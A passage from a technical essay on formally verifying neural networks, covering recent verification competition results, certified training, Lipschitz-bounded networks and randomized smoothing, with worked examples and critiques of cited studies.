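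Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%. That rate makes verification look easier than it is. Only 1,493 of the solved instances were proofs that a network has the required property. The other 1,082 were counterexamples, which show that it doesn't. In addition, 1,080 of the regular instances came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Of the 124 instances it failed to solve, 123 came from three benchmarks of image classifiers.

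The 2026 competition had thirteen tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances and all 245 extended ones. Its success rate on the regular track fell slightly, to 94%, because the track now included harder benchmarks. On the sixteen benchmarks carried over from 2025, two of them revised, its rate rose from 95.4% to 96.5%.

Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second, solving 3,108 regular instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Language models are reducing the labor of building verifiers, as they are with proofs of software. But a verifier that reports "proved" usually doesn't produce a proof that others can check, so people have to trust Vibecheck's code, whereas Rocq can check the proofs Claude writes in it. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring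 proofs from the tools as a longer-term goal.

### Parameter count as a predictor

The competition's networks vary widely in size, so its results can show whether parameter count predicts difficulty. The table lists eight benchmarks by the size of their largest network, with α,β-CROWN's results. Unsolved instances include crashes and undecided runs as well as timeouts, because the published tables do not separate them.

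| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | 2025: solved / unsolved | 2026: solved / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 / 0 | 186 / 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 / 75 | 123 / 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 / 25 | 177 / 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 / 71 | 160 / 40 |
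| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 / 0 | 32 / 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 / 0 | 20 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 / 0 | 18 / 0 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of failures. They are most common for the vision transformers, which have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16.

The number of inputs is a better predictor of whether a verifier will succeed. Seven benchmarks in the two competitions have at most six inputs that vary, and their networks range from 275 parameters to 68 million. α,β-CROWN solved all 430 of their instances in 2025 and 429 in 2026. The image generators show how a large network can have so few inputs. Each takes five inputs, a distance and four random numbers, and turns them into a picture of a vehicle that far ahead, made up of thousands of numbers. A second network then estimates the distance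 from the picture, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the distance requested.

Networks with many inputs can still be easy to verify. One benchmark asks whether image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters give the same answer when a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter. The classifiers take 5,376 inputs, yet α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances in both years. A small radius probably leaves most units stable, as it did for the two-unit network in the first section.

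Verifiers had some success on VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, but the test had only 18 instances, which ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. Tools had an average of 20 minutes per instance, compared with 100 seconds for each vision transformer instance. The results show that a verifier can handle some properties of a network this size, but not that it could certify most images at a useful radius.

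The vision transformers, which are the same type of network as today's language models, are hard to verify mainly because their *attention* layers multiply together numbers that all depend on the input and also apply exponentials. Splitting an unstable ReLU unit leaves a straight line in each case, so enough splits make the calculation exact, but splitting the range of a product or an exponential leaves shorter pieces of curve that the verifier must still approximate.

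Because of this, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, simplified the transformers before anyone tried to verify them. The team used only two or three layers, reduced the number of attention units, and replaced one of the usual operations with an easier one. The resulting networks classify about 60% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, which is poor by modern standards. Each color value was also allowed to change by only 1/255 of its full range. In 2026, one tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the team had removed nearly all of the instances with known counterexamples, so the benchmark could hardly have exposed a false proof.

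The smallest networks in the table can also be difficult. The drone benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable across a region of states far larger than the neighborhood of one input. In 2025 only α,β-CROWN solved any of the 80 instances. In 2026 Vibecheck also solved them all, but no other tool proved any. PyRAT, for instance, proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16 but none of the 68 provable properties of this 275-parameter system.

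Parameter counts can also be misleading. The lattice networks had several parallel paths, which many verifiers cannot read, so their designer rewrote each network as a single fully connected one in which many of the parameters are zero. This increased the parameter count without changing the function the network computes.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparisons between benchmarks mix up size, architecture, training, radius and time limit. Two of the benchmarks come closer to a controlled experiment.

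ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, takes a network and a property and produces a different network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by making stable units unstable. A simple way to achieve the effect is to take a unit whose input x always lies between 2 and 4, so that it outputs x, and replace it with

3 + ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(3 − x).

This also equals x, but both of its units are unstable. The network behaves the same way, so the property is still true if it was true before, but the verifier has more work to do.

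In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes altered networks with the originals. In 2026, it solved all 120 instances in a new set. Unstable units therefore make a network harder to verify, even when its function stays the same, but better verifiers can handle at least those added artificially.

The other experiment varied width, the number of units per layer. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained standard and wider versions of image classifiers, using a method that makes networks easier to verify. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The radius is a fraction of the full range of each color value.

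| Images and radius | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

With the architecture, data and radius held fixed, extra width more than doubled the timeouts in one comparison, raised them by 70% in another and made no difference in the third. Two widths are too few to show whether verification time grows exponentially or more slowly. Timeouts are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the verifier quickly finds counterexamples when a network is easy to attack. A change in timeouts may therefore reflect how many images are borderline as well as how hard each proof is.

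### Who chooses the tasks

Entrants vote on which benchmarks to use and have a reason to prefer those their own tools can handle. In 2025 the benchmarks with VGG-16, the vision transformers and the drone controller each received votes from fewer than half of the entrants, so none of them counted toward the 95% success rate. All three were in the regular track in 2026. Entrants also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular ones in 2026.

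Filtering, by contrast, made some benchmarks harder. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team first removed the images for which CROWN, an early version of its linear-bound method, could already prove robustness. For the vision transformers, it removed both the easily proved images and those that a strong attack could break. These three benchmarks account for 140 of α,β-CROWN's 209 failures in 2026. Its failure rate on unfiltered images would be lower, perhaps much lower.

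SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that Kaulen entered in 2026, helps show how much the more advanced techniques contribute. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and stops without splitting anything. Running without a GPU, it produced 544 proofs on the regular track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was almost unnecessary there. On CIFAR-100, it proved none, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, which is expected because CROWN had already filtered the images.

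The competition results also reflect preparation by experts, since many teams choose different methods or settings for different benchmarks. Someone who runs the winning tool on a new kind of network may therefore get worse results than the competition suggests. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, is not tuned to individual benchmarks.

### Pruning the search

Most recent speed-ups come from avoiding cases. Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, uses each linear bound to discard inputs that cannot violate the property. In the small example, the loosest linear bound was f ≤ 1 + x, whose maximum of 2 was too high to prove the property by itself. But a violation needs f to be above 1.5, which this bound allows only if x is above 0.5, so the verifier can discard everything from −1 to 0.5. For the remaining inputs, both units are active and f equals 1, which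 completes the proof without a split.

Kaulen and colleagues report that the technique cut the problem size and total running time by more than half for stability proofs like the drone benchmark. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses a similar idea, repeatedly narrowing the set of inputs that might be unsafe.

Verifiers can also save work by sharing a proof between cases. Suppose a verifier proves the property in a case where it has fixed ten units, but the proof relied only on unit 3 being active and unit 8 being inactive. The verifier can then skip every other case with those two settings, which a quarter of all the patterns share. NeuralSAT borrows this technique from programs that solve logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, and α,β-CROWN turns results from finished cases into additional cutting planes.

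Improvement has been uneven. Between 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN's score on CIFAR-100 rose from 129 to 160 out of 200, but its score on the vision transformers fell by two. The organizers often draw new instances each year, so small changes mean little, but the gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to be chance. Pruning helps when many cases fail for the same reason, or when most of the inputs are far from a violation, but the worst case is still exponential.

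### Memory

The total time a proof takes is roughly the number of cases times the time per case. Unstable units mainly affect the number of cases, while the size of the network affects the time per case, partly through memory use.

The GPUs available to entrants had 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing the parameters of VGG-16 takes only about half a gigabyte, but linear bounds can take far more. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 100,352 units. A linear bound for one unit may need a coefficient for each of the 150,528 inputs, so one bound for every unit could require 15 billion numbers, or about 60 gigabytes. To save memory, verifiers can skip stable units, use the fact that some units depend on only part of the image, or work through a layer in batches, which takes longer.

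Large networks also leave less memory for working on many cases at once, which is the main advantage of a GPU. Agate, a new tool in 2026, had to handle fewer cases at once on benchmarks with large models. The nnenum team spent part of the year reducing the memory its tool needs for convolutional layers.

More or larger GPUs would ease the memory limit, and companies that train large models already own many. Memory is therefore a matter of budget, at least for networks somewhat larger than VGG-16. The exponential number of cases is a more serious obstacle, because extra hardware allows only a few more levels of splitting.

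### Networks in use

Verifiers can already handle small networks with a clear job and a short specification, and for some purposes these networks are large enough to be practical. The competition includes networks with up to 37 million parameters that manage databases, and networks with up to 262,000 parameters that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Collins Aerospace proposed the aircraft benchmark as a realistic use of neural networks in future avionics. α,β-CROWN solved every instance of both benchmarks in 2025 and 2026.

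Large language models are beyond the reach of present verifiers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Loading it at two bytes per parameter would take 350 gigabytes of memory. The transformer results suggest that architecture would be an obstacle for present verifiers long before memory was, since α,β-CROWN leaves more than a third of the instances unsolved on transformers with only about 70,000 parameters.

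A few researchers have tried larger transformers with weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check of whether the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 keeps the same choice of next token (a word or part of a word) under tiny changes to its internal numbers. At a radius of 0.002, 40% of 50 samples passed. The method multiplies its estimates by a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose because it produced no false verdicts in their tests. Those tests covered 150 combinations of sample and radius for GPT-2. Because the safety factor rests on testing, the result is useful evidence but not a proof.

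The competition's main language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids the problem by verifying only a small part of the system. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units then classifies the sentence, for example by whether it asks if the user is talking to a robot. The verifier checks that the network gives the same answer for every point in a box in this 30-dimensional space. The box contains the rephrasings that the researchers generated, but the proof does not cover the language model, so other ways of asking the question may fall outside the box.

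The benchmark's designers suggest using such verified networks as filters for larger language systems. Such a filter resembles the small checking mechanism that Anderson's panel wanted, except that it receives only what an unverified language model passes to it.

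## Networks trained to be easy to verify

Most teams in the verification competition had to verify networks they could not change. Someone training a network can steer its parameters toward values that make a proof easy. *Certified training* does this by including a verifier's bounds in the quantity that training minimizes. It also allows a nearly controlled test of the maxim, because two networks can have the same layers and number of parameters and differ only in how they were trained. If size alone made proofs hard, both networks would be equally hard to verify.

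### One architecture, two kinds of training

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared pairs of networks on several image datasets. Both networks in each pair used CNN-7, a standard seven-layer design. The first had *adversarial training*, in which an attack alters each training image to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered images. The second had certified training and also learned to match the first network's internal features.

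De Palma ran a strong set of attacks on both networks and gave a verifier up to ten minutes per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves no change within the radius alters the answer. TinyImageNet has 200 image classes, and ImageNet64 has 1,000.

| Images and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
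|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
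| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Certified | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two networks resist attack about equally well. The adversarially trained one may be robust on nearly three-quarters of the images, but the verifier could prove this for almost none of them. Certified training made most of the other network's robustness provable without changing the number of parameters. The two training recipes also differed in length and optimization method, but neither difference is likely to explain the gap of 63 percentage points in images proven robust.

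Verification also took less time. De Palma verified the certified network for 8/255 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in under eight hours, or less than three seconds per image. The adversarially trained networks took so long to verify that De Palma tried only 500 images.

Training the networks to be easy to verify lowered standard accuracy by 7 points at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius and by 23 at the larger one. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, whereas a good modern design with ordinary training classifies well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

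### The interval loss

Most certified training uses the interval bounds described in the previous section. For each training image, the computer takes these steps:

1. It computes interval bounds for every layer, letting each input number vary by up to r in either direction. In the first layer, the margin of error on a weighted sum is r times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights 2 and −1 and r = 0.1, it is 0.3.
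2. From the last layer's bounds, it finds a lower bound on the gap between the correct class's score and each other class's score.
3. It computes the usual training loss as if the network had produced these worst-case gaps. With two classes and a gap of m, that loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the early recipe, which minimizes κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the interval loss. During training, κ falls from 1 to 0 while the radius grows from zero to its final value. Starting with the full radius would make training unstable.

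The two-unit network from the first section shows both the benefit and the price. With adjustable parameters b and w, its score is

s(x) = b − w·max(0, x) − w·max(0, −x),

and it answers "A" when s is positive. The original network had b = 1.5 and w = 1. At x = 0 with radius 1, the interval bound on the score is b − 2w = −0.5, so the interval loss is 0.97, although the ordinary loss is only 0.20. Reducing w to 0.5 raises the bound to 0.5, and the interval proof succeeds. But the network now answers "B" only when x is more than 3 from zero, where before it did so beyond 1.5.

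No other choice of b and w avoids this. The interval proof works only if b − 2w is positive, and b − 2w is the score at x = 2. Any network of this form that intervals can certify at 0 must therefore answer "A" at 2. If the right answer at 2 is "B", the original network was correct and robust, and interval training must replace it with one that is wrong at 2.

### Training for stable units

An older method is designed to reduce the number of cases that a complete verifier may have to check. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) added a penalty for unstable units. If a unit's input lies between l and u, the product l × u is negative when the unit is unstable and positive when it is stable. The penalty, −tanh(1 + l × u), therefore falls as a unit becomes stable. They also pushed many weights to zero. Sparse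 weights alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and stable units made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

This is the reverse of the ReluSplitter experiment in the previous section, which made verification harder by adding unstable units. Together, the two results are good evidence that unstable units cause much of the difficulty. But a stable unit is linear across the whole permitted region, so a network with few unstable units is close to linear around each training image, which limits what it can compute there.

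De Palma's results suggest that sparse weights may also help. The adversarially trained network for TinyImageNet reached 17.4% certified accuracy without certified training, while the one for ImageNet64 reached zero at the same radius. De Palma trained the TinyImageNet network with a penalty on large weights that was ten times as strong, and such a penalty tends to push weights to zero. The two networks also differed in their data and length of training, so the penalty may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

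### What relaxations cannot prove

A relaxation tighter than intervals would certify the original two-unit network, but there is a limit to how tight a convex relaxation can be if it treats each unit separately. For a single unstable unit, the tightest convex relaxation is a triangle. Its lower edges follow the ReLU, and its upper edge is the straight line joining the ReLU's two endpoints.

A network that uses two units to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, always outputs zero. But at x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows each unit to output anything from 0 to 0.5 and doesn't require the two outputs to be equal. The best upper bound it can give on the difference is therefore 0.5.

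In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues exactly solved the best relaxation that treats each unit separately, for a range of networks. This took more than 22 CPU-years. The relaxation did little better than the fast approximations already in use, and a large gap remained between the images that attacks could break and those that it could certify. The barrier applies to such relaxations when they are used without splitting cases. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN get past it by splitting units and adding constraints that involve several units at once, which takes more computation.

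Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as one likes and has nearly exact interval bounds. Two years later, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The theorems are compatible because the first allows a different network for each level of precision, while the second takes the network as fixed. The network in the first theorem may be far too large to build, and training is not guaranteed to find it.

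### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

Training with tighter relaxations often produces worse networks, even though tighter relaxations can certify more functions. Jovanović and colleagues called this the paradox of certified training. Their explanation, as summarized in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize.

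Changing the previous section's example shows how a verifier's bound can jump. Let f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + t), where x lies between −1 and 1 and t is a parameter close to zero. The verifier CROWN bounds the second unit from below with a straight line, which has slope 1 if the unit's input range extends further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. When t is slightly positive, the upper bound on f is (x + 1) − (x + t), or about 1. When t is slightly negative, the bound is x + 1, which reaches 2. The CROWN bound therefore jumps as t crosses zero, while the interval bound stays at 2. Training takes small steps in the direction that reduces the loss, and the slope of the loss does not reflect a nearby jump.

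The pattern has exceptions. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid that computes its final bounds with CROWN's lines and everything else with intervals. In the results De Palma compiled, it certifies fewer CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 than intervals alone (54.0% against 56.2%), but more on TinyImageNet (22.1% against 19.8%) and ImageNet64 (8.7% against 6.1%). Poor settings also hurt its performance. Kaulen and colleagues raised its standard accuracy at 2/255 by nearly 6% through automatic tuning.

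Balauca and colleagues average the loss over small random changes to the parameters, which smooths out the jumps and makes tight relaxations usable in training. A more common remedy is to keep the intervals but rely on them less. SABR computes interval bounds over only a small part of the permitted region, around the altered image that an attack found. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the loss on the altered image and the interval loss. In De Palma's experiments at 2/255, the interval loss had a weight of only 0.4%. With either method, the loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training alone gives no guarantee and a complete verifier has to supply the proofs afterward.

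These methods have helped much more at small radii than at large ones:

| Images and radius | Intervals alone: standard / certified | De Palma's method: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.1% / 56.2% | 81.6% / 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9% / 35.0% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 16.0% / 6.1% | 28.2% / 14.0% |

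Years of work raised certified accuracy at radius 8/255 by half a point. Kaulen and colleagues found the same stagnation when they tuned the main methods equally, and the oldest methods were still among the best at that radius. In June 2026, Melis and colleagues reported that imitating the first network's output scores instead of its internal features raised certified accuracy by up to a further 5.4 points in their own setup.

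The published figures are somewhat too high because researchers in this field usually tune their methods on the test images, as De Palma did. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the CIFAR-10 results were worse in every comparison they made.

Even these networks can take many hours to verify. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks they trained with MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change how the methods compared. Most of the computing time therefore went on a few difficult images.

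### A comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) suggests that interval training fails on harder images. The researchers trained small networks with about 191,000 parameters and tested them on 512 images at each radius. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, interval training reached 78% verified accuracy at a radius of 0.08, compared with 65% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.006, interval training reached 1%, no better than ordinary training, while adversarial training reached 67%. They suggest that interval errors grow with the number of inputs, which rises from 784 on MNIST to 3,072 on CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the CIFAR-10 images are also more complex.

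The number of inputs cannot be the main reason, because well-tuned interval training of CNN-7 certifies 56% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255, or about 0.008. The comparison was also uneven because, on CIFAR-10, Deshmukh and colleagues used a radius of 2/255 for interval training but 8/255 for adversarial training, and never gave the interval loss more than half the weight.

Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. The verified accuracy of interval training on MNIST rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A single network's verified accuracy should not rise with the radius, beyond sampling error, because a proof for a large radius also covers every smaller one. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 94% at the smallest radius, far above the expected standard accuracy of such a small network without convolutions. The figure may count unchanged answers whether or not they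 are correct. If so, a network that gives nearly the same answer to every input would score well. The study is reasonable evidence that interval training needs careful tuning, but weak evidence that it cannot work on complex images.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Another approach avoids both case splitting and relaxations by limiting how sensitive the network can be. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. The smallest such L is the function's *Lipschitz constant*. Distance here usually means straight-line distance, calculated over all the input numbers together.

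A certificate follows from this constant and the *margin* M, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the input moves by d, the list of scores moves by at most L × d. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. Each then changes by L × d/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 × L × d. The answer cannot change while this is less than M, so the network is robust within a radius of

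M / (√2 × L).

A large margin certifies only a small radius unless the Lipschitz constant L is also small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary network whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image is 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of 0.07. By the formula, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A network built to have a constant of 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image with a margin of only 0.34.

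The hard part is determining L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With twenty such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about a trillion.

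Designers avoid this by using *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it in any direction. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any chain of them. ReLU units never stretch differences either, so they do not raise the bound. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- A penalty can push the weights toward orthogonality, though this does not guarantee that they reach it.
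- The program can compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For two numbers, the parameter could be an angle and the matrix a rotation by that angle.
- The training procedure can start from orthogonal matrices and take only steps that keep them orthogonal.

Certifying an input then takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division. The effort is proportional to the network's size, so the effort claim does not hold for these networks. This doesn't contradict the NP-completeness of exact verification, because the certificate is incomplete and misses many robust inputs. The certificate also assumes exact arithmetic, and Murray (2026) demonstrated in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can make it false.

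Attention layers in transformers do not fit this scheme, because the products they compute have no fixed limit on how sensitive they are to their inputs. The function x², for instance, gets steeper without limit as x grows. Researchers have designed substitutes whose sensitivity is limited, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

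### Width, depth and data

Until recently, Lipschitz-bounded networks were small, and making them bigger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method in the list above and replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image data. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters. They tested how size affects results using 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a straight-line radius of 1. Parameter counts in the table are approximate.

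| Parameters | Certified accuracy, 32 layers of increasing width | Certified accuracy, increasing depth at fixed width |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 30.0% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of the parameters through extra width adds 1.6 to 2 points, with no sign of leveling off. Extra depth stops helping at about 64 layers, though this result is less certain because another table in the same paper gives 28.9% for what appears to be the same 128-layer network. The gain from width contrasts with the interval-trained networks in the previous section, where extra width caused more timeouts in two of three comparisons, whereas Lipschitz certificates have no timeouts because they involve no search.

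Larger networks improve certified accuracy consistently only when they have enough training data. On CIFAR-10, increasing a network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a straight-line radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, or fitting the training images too closely. After they added artificially generated images, a network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% standard accuracy and certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

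These percentages can't be compared with those for interval training because the radii measure different things. A straight-line radius of 36/255 allows one color value to change by 36 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values to change by about two-thirds of a level each. The interval radius of 2/255 allows every value to change by two levels at once.

On the full ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy. The best earlier certified accuracies without generated images were 37.6% and 14.2%, respectively. ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters, has a standard accuracy of about 76%.

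### Economy of mechanism in the learned function

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designs to be simple and small so that people could check them. Certified training seems to apply the same principle to the function a network computes rather than to its parts. The network keeps all its parameters but computes a simpler function, which is less accurate but provides more assurance. This happens in the two-unit example, and stable units make a network closer to linear around its training images.

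However, lost expressive power explains only part of the lost accuracy. De Palma's imitation method and the tuning by Kaulen and colleagues both raised standard accuracy without changing the architecture, so the same network could already represent better functions than earlier training had found. The paradox of tighter relaxations also suggests that the difficulty of training matters.

For Lipschitz-bounded networks, the limit on sensitivity is even less restrictive in principle. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 divides its Lipschitz constant by 100 and leaves every answer the same. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that some ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any function with a constant of at most 1, at least when there is a single output. With two classes, a large enough network can therefore produce almost any pattern of answers within the limit, though the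 margins may be tiny. In practice, these networks probably lack size, data and better training, which fits the steady gains from width.

If so, assurance requires a function that is simple in the sense of being insensitive to small changes in its input, but a network that is both insensitive and accurate seems to need more parameters than an ordinary one. LipNeXt has nearly 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and is still 19 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. ResNet-50 is the simpler network by parameter count, but LipNeXt is the one with certificates.

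The simplicity may also suit only one kind of verifier, whereas a reader who finds a program simple can usually explain it to another reader. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) tested two verifiers on an MNIST network trained with a relaxation that neither verifier uses. One verifier certified 14% of the images and the other 22%, while the two together certified 36%, so they must have certified almost entirely different images. Attacks showed that at most 48% could be robust. The slower verifier often failed to finish, which accounts for some of the shortfall.

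## Certificates from random sampling

Relaxations, case splitting and Lipschitz bounds all depend on a network's internal structure. An evaluator can also run a system on many random inputs and count the failures, without looking inside it. Complexity doesn't affect the statistics, which are the same for a ten-line program and a network with a trillion parameters, but it still makes assurance harder in other ways.

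### Testing software without reading it

Suppose a program fails on each random input with probability q. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is less than α if q is greater than about ln(1/α)/n. After n tests with no failures, an evaluator can state with confidence 1 − α that q is below ln(1/α)/n. At 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so after 10,000 tests with no failures, the evaluator can conclude that the program fails on fewer than about one input in 2,200.

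This formula depends on the required reliability but not on the program's size. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Showing by testing, at 99% confidence, that a system meets this requirement takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than 50 years.

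Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates fell as testers removed bugs. They extended each trend to the point where the program would be reliable enough to control an aircraft. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The test time depends heavily on how many inputs the system receives, because each is a chance to fail, and a flight controller receives ten or more per second. For a system that receives one input a month, their formula gives an expected test time of only 16 days if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second.

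Complexity can still matter by affecting what the evaluator believes before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an evaluator with no prior opinion, who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be much more confident after the same test, the evaluator must already have had some confidence in the program. Littlewood and Strigini accept a simple design as one reason for such confidence, so evaluators of a complex program start with less.

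The tests must also resemble real use, which rules out this method against attackers, who search for the rare inputs that random tests miss.

### How randomized smoothing works

In *randomized smoothing*, the defender adds randomness to deal with attackers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier, whose answer at an input x is the one the base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to x. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), with standard deviation σ, and is independent for each number in the input.

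Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer, A, on a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier also answers A at every input within a straight-line distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average, that has a share p of the curve's area below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 3 for p = 0.9987.

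To see why, suppose an attacker can choose both the base classifier and the change to x, provided that A still wins a share p of the noisy copies of x. The attacker's best choice is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, with x on A's side. For A to win exactly a share p, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. If the attacker moves the input that far, it lands on the boundary, and half of its noisy copies fall on each side. After any smaller move, A keeps its majority. The argument covers every base classifier, so it holds for any number of layers and for networks that use attention, which is hard for the verifiers in the competition.

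Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run it on n new copies, typically 100,000, and count how often that answer appears.
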